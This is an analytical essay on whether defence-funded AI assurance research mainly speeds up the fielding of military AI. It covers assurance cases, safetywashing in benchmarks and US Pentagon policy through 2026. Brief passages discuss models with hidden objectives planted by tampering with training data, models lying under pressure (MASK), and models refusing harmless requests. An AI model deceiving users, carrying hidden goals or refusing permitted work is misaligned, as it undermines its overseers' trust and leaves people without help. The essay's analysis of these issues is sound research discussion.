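# Does AI assurance research mainly help militaries field AI?

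## What AI assurance is, and the case against funding it through defence

AI assurance is the work of using evidence and argument to justify confidence that an AI system will do what it should and will not do what it should not. Engineers have long done comparable work for aircraft, railway signals and nuclear plants. Machine learning makes it harder because a system's behaviour comes from its training data, not from written rules that people can inspect. Armed forces want software that finds targets, flies aircraft and drafts plans, and they pay universities, companies and non-profit laboratories to work out how to tell whether it works.

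Supporters of defence-funded AI assurance research expect it to reduce accidents and attacks on the wrong targets. Critics reply that commanders will use a weapon more if they can rely on it, so the research mainly speeds up fielding, the step at which a system reaches operational forces. Most of the public evidence on this dispute comes from the United States.

### Trust, trustworthiness and testing

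Defence documents often use the term "trusted AI" for several different kinds of trust, which Tate (2021) distinguished in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*. He wrote the paper under a Pentagon contract while working for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

Tate treats trustworthiness as a property of the system. In his account, a system is trustworthy to the extent that, when used correctly, it dependably does well what its makers intend and dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and that the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom, which is not trustworthy even if its software performs exactly as designed. He also cites image-reading software that helped doctors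 spot cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without raising detection rates in ordinary clinics.

Trust is how far a person is willing to rely on a system. An operator can switch off a good system or follow a bad one, so researchers usually aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's trustworthiness.

A system can also be trustworthy without anybody knowing it. Tate compares the present with the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry. He calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. Assurance is therefore always for a particular audience, and different audiences need different evidence. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it let the public know that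 the captain's wife was on the first flight, which may have reassured passengers but was of no use to a regulator.

Test and evaluation is the formal military process of measuring whether a system works before and after fielding. The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter on the Department of the Air Force, describes two traditional stages. In developmental testing, engineers check that a system meets its technical specifications and is safe to fly. In operational testing, representative users try to carry out a mission with it under conditions as close as possible to combat. A system that fails goes back for more engineering, and one that passes both stages is cleared for operational use. In Tate's framework, testing produces the evidence for the assurance argument. The National Academies committee agreed and recommended that the Air Force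 adopt the framework.

The committee also concluded that the traditional testing process fails for AI. A deployed model is certain to encounter conditions that its training data did not contain, and a mislabelled object in an image may then influence a targeting decision. The Department of Defense has begun to address this problem in its guidance. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier stage of testing and warns that the performance of black-box components is unknown in untested scenarios. The guidebook applies to machines that act physically in the world, not to software that only advises a human. It recommends several methods, including the assurance case, which is meant to bridge the gap between a finite set of tests and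 open-ended use.

### How an assurance case works

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) set out a version for the US Defense Department, where several of them work. Their stated aim is to field AI faster without overlooking critical risks. The process has three phases: prepare for assurance, establish it, and maintain it. The top claim for every system is that, within its defined scope, it will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life. The hard part is defining "scope", "intended" and "unacceptable" for each system.

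The following example and its figures are invented. A drone carries a camera and a neural network that marks vehicles on an operator's screen as armoured or civilian, and the operator decides whether to strike. In the preparation phase, the developers write down the scope (daylight, clear weather, altitudes of 100 to 400 metres, open country in one region), the intended outcome (the network marks armoured vehicles) and the risks the responsible officials will not accept, above all marking a civilian vehicle as armoured. They then break the top claim into sub-claims and look for evidence for each.

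| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The network marks at least 90% of armoured vehicles | Flights over a test range with real vehicles, plus simulated scenes | The range has few of the enemy's own vehicle types |
| It marks fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as armoured | 3,000 separate passes over civilian vehicles without a false mark | Rare farm and building machinery is missing from the test set |
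| Operators reject false marks and act on true ones | Simulated missions in which testers plant errors | Operators may check more carefully in an exercise than ten hours into a real shift |
| Decoys and altered images seldom fool the network | Attacks by a red team, testers who play the enemy | The red team can try only the tricks it knows |
| Performance holds up in service | Monitoring of incoming images, and a new test after each retraining | Crews may never learn what a marked vehicle really was |

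The sub-claims about detection, false marks and operators correspond to Tate's conditions for trustworthiness. The sub-claim about deception responds to inputs that an enemy crafts to mislead the model, and the one about performance in service responds to drift, which occurs when real conditions gradually diverge from the training data. Kapusta and colleagues treat both weaknesses as specific to AI.

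Checking even one number, such as the false-mark figure, can take a lot of testing. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no error in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So testers who see no error in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error. If there is one false mark, the requirement rises to about 4,700 trials. The trials also have to be independent and representative of real use, so 3,000 frames of the same forty trucks, filmed in one dry week, would provide very little evidence despite their number.

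Specialists call an objection like the one about the dry week a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of assurance case, asks developers to search for defeaters systematically and record how they answered them. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a tractor that the network marks as a tank. An undercutting defeater, such as the dry week, is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, whether or not the claim is true. Developers can answer a defeater with more evidence, change the system, or narrow its scope, for example by ruling out winter flights. If none of these works, they can keep the objection in the case as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, treats a residual doubt as a risk that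 somebody must accept for the system to go into use. For the drone, an official would have to accept the risk that the network marks a combine harvester as a tank.

The method does not set the limit of 1 in 1,000. Kapusta and colleagues prescribe no acceptable level of performance or risk, and leave developers to set the criteria for each system. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to that kind of latitude. They argue that a safety case (an assurance case about safety) can only show that a system meets a threshold, and that the threshold has to come from a prior, democratic judgement about how much risk a society will bear. They give the safety integrity levels of conventional engineering as an example of explicit thresholds. The lowest level permits a system to fail on 1% to 10% of the occasions when it has to act, and the highest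 on 0.001% to 0.01%. Showing that the drone's rate of false marks meets even the looser end of the highest level would take about 30,000 passes without a false mark.

So a case can fail, or succeed only for a much smaller scope than the developers wanted. Acceptance is also provisional, because a major change to the system or the discovery of an unanticipated risk during the maintenance phase calls for a new assessment.

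### The critics' argument in four premises

Critics of defence funding start with the part of assurance that measures how well a weapon works, as the drone's detection rate does. In March 2026 the company AE Studio announced *AICRAFT* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The project uses money from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to give alignment researchers two weeks of engineering help with untested ideas. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Mordechai Rorvig commented on the post, objecting that militaries are the worst possible actors from the standpoint of misuse. He asked what military alignment could be for, except to make AI as dangerous as possible, and compared the announcement to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference.

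Others have made related points that were not about the military. Andrew Critch, in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, argued that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who adopts it, and that companies almost instantly turn better control over AI into faster products. David Krueger, in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, described a "ditch of danger" in which nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but a partly improved one is useful enough to create a huge incentive to deploy it before it is trustworthy.

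None of them lays the argument against defence-funded assurance out step by step. A full version would run:

1. A lack of assurance keeps many military AI systems from being fielded.
2. Defence-funded research removes that obstacle.
3. The added use outweighs the safety gained.

If all of that is true, the work mainly adds military capability. It does not yet follow that a researcher should refuse the money. For that the argument needs one more premise:

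4. Declining the money would change the outcome.

These are claims about effects. Someone who thinks it is wrong to work for a military regardless of the consequences can refuse to do so without accepting any of these claims, and part of Rorvig's objection seems to be of this kind.

The claim that a lack of assurance holds fielding back depends on what officials do when assurance is missing. Tate says they can either field systems of unknown trustworthiness or keep to what they can show to be trustworthy. Evidence that they regularly field systems anyway would count against the claim, as would evidence that budgets, procurement rules or poor data better explain the delays. One speaker told the National Academies committee that an AI capability may perform so compellingly that leaders will have to decide whether to field it without full trust. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* describes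 Lavender and Gospel, AI systems that select targets in Gaza, as in use with allegedly no oversight or validation of their reliability. A few such cases would not refute the claim, since it concerns many systems and not all, but a whole class of systems fielded without assurance would seriously weaken it.

Whether defence-funded research removes the obstacle depends partly on whether militaries use the results. The people who shared the post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, about a programme of DARPA and two civilian agencies, hoped it would help bring alignment research into government and military applications. Evidence against the premise would include programmes that ended in papers no test office ever used, and programmes whose findings led officials to cancel, delay or restrict a system. Khlaaf and Myers West expect rigorous assurance to act as a barrier. They argue that established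 safety engineering would deem many AI systems unfit for military use, and that developers speed adoption by keeping terms such as "safety case" while dropping the requirements behind them. The AI Now Institute, where both work, sees strong grounds for a moratorium on military AI until sufficient assurance exists. If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, critics should object to weak assurance, since good assurance would hold fielding back.

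The premise about added use depends on how often forces use a system and how much harm each use does. If assurance halves the harm per use, use has to more than double before total harm rises. Evidence of modest growth in use would therefore weaken the critics' case, as would evidence that assured systems mostly replace something worse. The word "outweighs" also involves a value judgement. A reader who thinks that a particular military's strength prevents wars will not count extra capability as a harm, and may reject the premise while accepting all the critics' facts.

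Judging whether refusal would change anything requires evidence on whether other researchers would do the same work about as well and about as soon. In a reply to Rorvig, one writer made a similar argument, that the department would go on building AI without alignment researchers, but with fewer and worse alignment properties. On this view, refusal would still matter, because it would make the deployed systems worse. The argument also assumes that those systems get deployed either way, which is hard to reconcile with AE Studio's own case for *AICRAFT*, that military deployment requires reliability guarantees which deceptive or unpredictable systems cannot meet. If the department cannot field AI without this research, withholding it could slow fielding, which is what the critics want. If the department would field the systems regardless, refusal would lose most of that effect, but the critics'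 first premise would also be in doubt.

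## When reliability is a safety gain and when it is a military capability

Weighing added use against the safety gained requires deciding whose safety counts. A more reliable weapon can protect its operator, friendly troops, civilians near the target, the adversary's wider population, or everyone exposed to advanced AI, and it may protect one group at another's expense. For example, Auto GCAS, software that pulls a fighter jet out of a dive when the pilot fails to, saves pilots, who can then fly more bombing missions. It does not make the people under those missions any safer.

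Khlaaf and Myers West define safety, in its conventional engineering sense, as preventing a system from affecting its environment in an undesirable or hazardous way, usually to protect lives or the environment, but sometimes to protect military assets. An army could therefore meet the definition by protecting its own tanks, so the definition doesn't settle whether greater reliability is a safety gain or a military capability. They want policymakers to consider "to whom safety is afforded", and whether human rights law or international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies, but they leave the answer open.

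Some reliability improvements also have wider benefits than others. If a defence agency pays for a way to tell whether a language model is deceiving its users, and the researchers publish it, hospitals and banks can use it too, whereas a better seeker for one missile helps only the force that owns the missile.

### Measuring, improving and building trust

People use "assurance" for several activities that affect fielding differently. Measuring means finding out how a system fails, for instance by flying the drone from the earlier example 3,000 times over civilian vehicles. The results can justify rejecting the drone as well as approving it. Improving means making the system fail less, for instance by retraining its network on pictures of combine harvesters. Trust-building means making people more willing to use the system, through demonstrations, training or a display that explains each recommendation.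 It may leave the system unchanged, as when American Airlines told passengers that the captain's wife was on board.

The critics' argument applies best to building trust in a system. If people use an unchanged system more, safety improves only if that system is better than what they would have used instead. Improving a system makes it both safer and more useful, so the balance between the two is an empirical question. The effect of measuring a system depends a lot on whether officials who see a bad result have the power and the inclination to act on it.

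Real projects mix these activities. A report on how a recogniser fails also shows its engineers what to repair, so an agency that pays only for measurement will usually get some improvement as well. If the tests impress the officers who watch them, those officers may also trust the recogniser more.

### Three hard cases

Suppose researchers halve the false positives of a drone's target recogniser. In this invented example, the drone passes 1,000 civilian and 50 armoured vehicles in a week, and the operator strikes every vehicle the recogniser marks. Before the improvement, it marks 20 civilian and 45 armoured vehicles. Afterwards, it marks 10 civilian vehicles and the same 45 armoured ones. The change is a safety gain because the operator strikes ten fewer civilian vehicles, and a military capability because the commander saves ten missiles.

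The effect on safety depends on how the researchers reduced the false marks. A recogniser scores each object and marks those above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off would reduce false marks, but it would also miss some armoured vehicles, perhaps finding 38 instead of 45. Civilians would be safer, but friendly troops would face seven more armoured vehicles. A better network separates the two kinds of vehicle more accurately, so the commander can choose how to use the improvement. Keeping the cut-off where it is produces 10 false marks and 45 true ones. Lowering it until the network produces the old 20 false marks finds 49 armoured vehicles, which turns the whole improvement into military capability and leaves civilians no safer than before.

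A fixed limit of 20 false marks per 1,000 would permit lowering the cut-off. Khlaaf and Myers West also cite a stricter engineering principle, under which developers reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and this would count against lowering it. Who benefits therefore depends on the rules for using the drone, which are probably set long after the researchers have published their paper.

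A method for detecting hidden objectives looks much more like safety research. A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues but that ordinary tests don't reveal. It could arise by accident in training, or an enemy could plant it by tampering with the training data. The same method could work on civilian models, so it might benefit everybody exposed to advanced AI. It is also a measuring tool, and its results can give officials a reason to keep a model out of service.

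But an imperfect detector can increase the number of bad models in service. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 of 100 models have a hidden objective, and that the detector catches half of those and never raises a false alarm. If officials would have fielded all 100 anyway, the detector removes five bad models. If they would have fielded none without a test, and now field every model that passes, they put 95 into service, including five bad ones. Whether the same detector reduces or increases the number of bad models in service therefore depends on whether officials were holding models back for lack of assurance, which is the critics' first premise.

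The third case is a strike system that obeys its commander perfectly. The commander orders it to destroy an ambulance carrying wounded people, which is unlawful, and it does so. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a study of AI safety benchmarks, would count the system as perfectly aligned because it follows its operator's goals. Tate's idea of trustworthiness also requires people to use the system correctly, so his verdict would depend on whether the makers count an unlawful strike as incorrect use. Khlaaf and Myers West are not quite consistent. In one passage they treat harm from a system's intended function as a safety issue, but in another they say that safety-critical risks concern failures in pursuing the intent, "and not the intent itself".

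Under a commander who keeps to the law, perfect obedience protects civilians and friendly troops, because the system won't misread an order and hit the wrong building. If the commander breaks the law, it removes a protection that human crews provide. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on an ambulance, and many armed forces require them to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. A perfectly obedient system would fire, so greater reliability makes the people in the ambulance less safe.

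Engineers could try to build in a refusal rule. The system would then have to judge facts it may be unable to see, such as whether an ambulance is carrying wounded people or ammunition, and a mistaken refusal could get friendly troops killed. Someone other than the commander would also have to control the rule, or the commander could switch it off. If the rule were secret, it would be a hidden objective, and a good detector would find it.

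### The charge of safety revisionism

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have made such questions harder to answer by replacing the methods and terms of safety-critical engineering with vaguer ones. They call this "safety revisionism".

Khlaaf and Myers West's model for judging risk properly is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and pioneered probabilistic risk analysis. Starr distinguished the risk a society will tolerate from the technical estimate of the risk a machine creates. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, technologists should estimate the risk and let others set the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now set the limit as well as estimate the risk.

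They argue, for example, that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a safety case to help set a robustness target, when the target should have come first. In their frameworks, companies promise that models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a number or saying what counts as a catastrophe. Another example is red-teaming, which in cybersecurity means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs and then adjusting its safeguards.

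Khlaaf and Myers West also object to relying on general benchmarks. They see no good reason to think that a model's score on puzzles shows whether it can select targets. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that design, and have no standard test for vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West also describe an Israeli algorithm that used cell-tower data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, but made no allowance for phones that were switched off or children who had none. Testing a specific claim about the count in realistic conditions would have had a good chance of exposing the error.

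All of this calls for stricter assurance, so it differs from the four-premise argument. *Mind the Gap*, an earlier paper by Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), argues that error-prone targeting and surveillance systems endanger civilians now, while policymakers concentrate on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It faults the debate for not testing military AI against narrow claims that evidence could refute, and suggests that militaries may have to keep their systems separate from commercial models. The 2025 paper says that proper testing should prevent casualties while "maximizing the destruction of intended adversaries" within the law of war, and the AI Now Institute's summary of it credits the older risk frameworks with helping the United States gain its military advantage. A critic who objects to added military capability as such could hardly welcome these views.

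Khlaaf and Myers West say that proper standards would easily have revealed the risks in military pilots of foundation models (general-purpose AI models), but they don't demonstrate this with a specific system. Their comparison with nuclear power is imperfect because people who live near a reactor can usually vote for the government that regulates it, while civilians near a target can't vote in the country that attacks them. They call for global bodies to set the limits, which would help such civilians only if armed forces accepted those limits. They also treat worries about an AI system's own intentions as speculative, but if an enemy planted an objective in a system by tampering with its data, that would be one of the supply-chain attacks they warn about.

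### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Researchers can also mislabel capability as safety without using engineering terms. Ren and colleagues called this mislabeling "safetywashing" and looked for it in benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks developers use to compare models.

They took 12 benchmarks of general capability, covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the scores of 26 chat models into a table *B* with one row per model and one column per benchmark. After putting the columns on a common scale, they computed the first principal component, PC₁, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. The capability score of model *i*, written (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ, is the sum of its scaled benchmark scores, each multiplied by its weight in PC₁. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

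They then ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability was near that level was hard to tell apart from a capability test. They treated anything below 0.4 as low. In the results below, a higher benchmark score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

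| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to bypass its safeguards | −0.31 |
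| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, and verbal arguments were a poor guide to which ones did. For example, researchers justify older robustness tests, which use deliberately tricky text, in much the same way as jailbreak tests, yet one of the older tests had a 0.82 correlation with capability.

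The choice of metric could matter as much as the subject of the research. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A recogniser that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, while one that is right 95% of the time and always reports 99% is overconfident. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. It is 0.21 for the calibrated recogniser and 0.05 for the overconfident one, because the score mixes calibration with accuracy. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20. An operator who needs to know when to doubt a recogniser should therefore prefer the measure of calibration error.

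A safety gain can be real even when the correlation is high. More capable systems may well cause fewer accidents, as the study acknowledges, though it adds that they could do more harm in malicious hands. It argues that developers would have made those gains anyway by building bigger models, and so should not present them as results of safety research. The study also says that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. That is plausible, but the correlations are not evidence for it, since they cannot show what anyone wrote in an application or why.

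A defence project can pass the safetywashing test and still add military capability, because "capability" in this study means general knowledge and reasoning, not military usefulness. Resistance to jailbreaks, for example, was only weakly related to general capability, but an army would value it highly in a model that an enemy might try to manipulate.

### Later tests

The 2024 study used models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which newer systems have surpassed. Later work supports its central warning, but the share of around half shouldn't be applied to current models or different benchmarks.

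Honesty is a good example. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated lying from being wrong. They asked a model a factual question neutrally to learn its belief, then pressured it to say something false, and counted its statement as a lie if it contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, training compute correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with honesty at −0.60. By contrast, *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for safety testing, reports that open models with more than 30 billion parameters averaged 0.47 on the same benchmark, against 0.40 for smaller ones, and also did better on two other honesty tests. Both findings may be right about the systems they covered, since parameter count is not the same as training compute and the models were different.

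Broader tests also give conflicting results. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, many of them conversations in which a simulated user applies increasing pressure. Models that behaved well in one respect tended to behave well in others, and a single factor explained 60% of the variation. That factor had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability, among the 19 models that had a score. Capability would then account for about half of the differences in alignment (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the common factor may just reflect developers training for several kinds of good behaviour at once. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models are inclined towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between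 safety and users' ratings of model quality.

The broadest of these comparisons supports the worry about labels. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. One widely reported bias score tracked reasoning better than other measures of bias did. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues caution that a concept such as bias may have several aspects, so weak agreement among its tests doesn't prove that they are badly made.

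A headline score can even reward a system that assesses nothing. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can read records of AI agents at work and judge if each is safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main metric, beating five of the 21 real models they tested. The metric gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. A military test that gave credit only for detecting threats would have the same flaw, and would favour a recognition system that marked every vehicle as armoured.

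Refusal is the exception most relevant to the obedient strike system. Desai and colleagues found that tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of accepting harmless ones measure different things, and that models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. If strike systems behaved like chatbots in this way, a system that reliably refused unlawful orders would also refuse some lawful ones, which would put friendly troops at risk. But the trade-off may not hold for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Wang and colleagues compared how well models recognised harmless records with how well they avoided completing harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models, which looked like a clear trade-off, but 0.02 with 18 models.

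## Does a lack of assurance hold back military AI?

The critics' first premise is that a lack of assurance keeps many military AI systems out of service. This is hard for outsiders to check, because a delay caused by missing evidence looks much like any other delay. A delay reflects a lack of assurance only when officials don't know whether the system works, not when they know it doesn't or have no money or contract to buy it.

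### The approvals a system has to pass

The strictest American review applies to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review such a weapon before formal development starts and again before fielding. They are supposed to see evidence from realistic tests that it will work against an enemy who adapts, so a lack of assurance is a formal ground for rejecting the weapon.

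The directive restricts autonomous weapons less than its reputation suggests. The original 2012 version neither banned them nor required a "human in the loop", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It also exempted some categories, such as cyber weapons, from the senior review. The 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the process, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. A list of the weapons that reviewers have delayed or rejected would show how much the directive holds back, but the department doesn't appear to have published one.

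An update to the directive is overdue. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and told it to revisit the text every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should cover software that picks targets and directs drones, as well as the drones themselves, which would put many more systems through the review. Under the current definition, a decision-support system, which recommends targets to a human who decides, is not an autonomous weapon, so this review doesn't delay it.

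Operational testing has a firmer legal basis, because federal law bars the largest weapons programmes from full production until they complete it. Prototypes and much purchased software fall outside that rule.

Software also needs an authority to operate, an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running it on a military network. This approval has more to do with break-ins and leaks than with whether a recogniser can tell a tank from a tractor. The department has kept the requirement and extended it to new uses of AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a human must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams writing proprietary software may use only AI services that have passed a formal cybersecurity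 approval.

Even after these approvals, a commander can decide not to use the system. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says troops will be responsible for deciding when to deploy AI and so need to understand its limits. Reluctance at this level is hard to measure because nobody has to formally record a decision not to use a system.

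### The official case that assurance speeds adoption

The Pentagon has argued that assurance speeds up fielding. In its *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022), a plan for putting its ethical principles into practice, the department wrote that its framework "enables us to move faster". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, summarises the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026): trust and accuracy overcome uncertainty and hesitancy, so people adopt AI sooner. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division, a small office at the centre of this work, had the task of speeding up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. It was also supposed to streamline policy and regulatory barriers.

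GAO seems to accept the reasoning. It warned that vacancies in the division and the lack of a charter for the council coordinating the work could slow efforts to field AI quickly, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) says that advanced AI is challenging to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake, because developers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The plan recommends that DARPA lead research on interpretability, control and robustness.

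Critics can fairly quote these statements to show that the people who pay for assurance research expect it to speed adoption, but the statements are weak evidence that it does. They come from documents that recommend more assurance work, and an official who wants a hurried department to spend money on safety has good reason to present safety as a way of going faster. None of the passages names a system that was kept out of service only because assurance evidence was missing. Tate describes a choice between fielding systems of unknown trustworthiness and fielding only what officials can justify. A lack of assurance holds back military AI only if officials choose the second option, and Tate's account doesn't establish that they do.

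### Drone boats that failed

The US Navy's drone boats are a more concrete case. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a test off California, one boat stalled and another hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. People familiar with the tests blamed software failures and human error. After the collision, the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied the control software.

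Unreliability clearly slowed this programme. But the Navy knew from its tests that the boats weren't ready, so it didn't lack assurance in the sense the premise requires. Research that only measures reliability might have exposed the faults sooner, without making the boats any more usable. Research that improves control software would have helped get them into service. The case supports a broader version of the premise, that poor reliability holds systems back, whether or not anyone has measured it.

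*As Pentagon Races to Deploy AI, Operational Challenges Highlight Risks* (Spredemann, 2026) describes similar trouble elsewhere, with mixed results from exercises in which systems stalled or software behaved unpredictably outside controlled environments. Such problems give a commander a reason to wait to use a system even when its paperwork is complete.

### The January 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has since told officials to wait for less. On 9 January 2026 he issued the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment and may have meant it as AI researchers do, but in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates it could also mean agreement between offices. Either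 way, he was telling officials not to wait until everything is in order.

He also listed "blockers" for the department to eliminate, including test and evaluation, certification, authorities to operate, data sharing, contracting and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, so it can't waive the operational tests that the law requires of the largest programmes. It could apparently waive many other testing rules, and perhaps the review under Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, though it may not have used this power. Congress could put more rules out of the board's reach by writing them into law. A Senate panel approved some on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

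Hegseth's list partly confirms the critics' premise, because if testing blocks fielding, at least some systems have been waiting for tests. But a department that wants to field systems quickly can either pay researchers to produce the evidence faster or stop requiring it. The less evidence it requires, the less assurance research affects how soon systems arrive.

Some of the changes save time without giving up much evidence. For example, the strategy calls for rapid reciprocity between authorities to operate, meaning that one office accepts another's approval instead of repeating the work. That seems reasonable as long as both offices use the software in a similar way.

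Thorough testing is harder to reconcile with the strategy's rule on new models. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Kapusta and colleagues call for a new assessment after every major change to a system. A ten-week test campaign, to pick a plausible figure, would miss the deadline by almost six weeks. Testers could still do quick checks on each model, or test the surrounding system independently of the model inside it, but they couldn't repeat a long campaign every time.

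The strategy also changes what officials get credit for. The department's AI office must track how fast flagship projects deploy and base future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how much it affects the mission. A project leader who delays fielding to collect more evidence will look slow. Funding based on mission impact might reward reliability somewhat, since a system that keeps failing won't achieve much.

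Supporters of this approach can say that it replaces one kind of evidence with another, because Hegseth wants operators to try systems in the field and report back within days. That could work well for a planning tool whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, but it would work badly for a target recogniser, whose mistakes may never be discovered.

The Pentagon is also in a hurry to field autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and its planning office is to prototype a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028. In early December, Project Agincourt's leaders set near-term deadlines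 for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests, so the organisation that wants the weapons would also run the tests that decide whether they are ready.

### Fewer independent testers

Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's independent test office. In May 2025 he ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, reduced to 46 people, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said this would remove redundant work and save about $300 million a year. Months earlier, the office had produced the department's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems.

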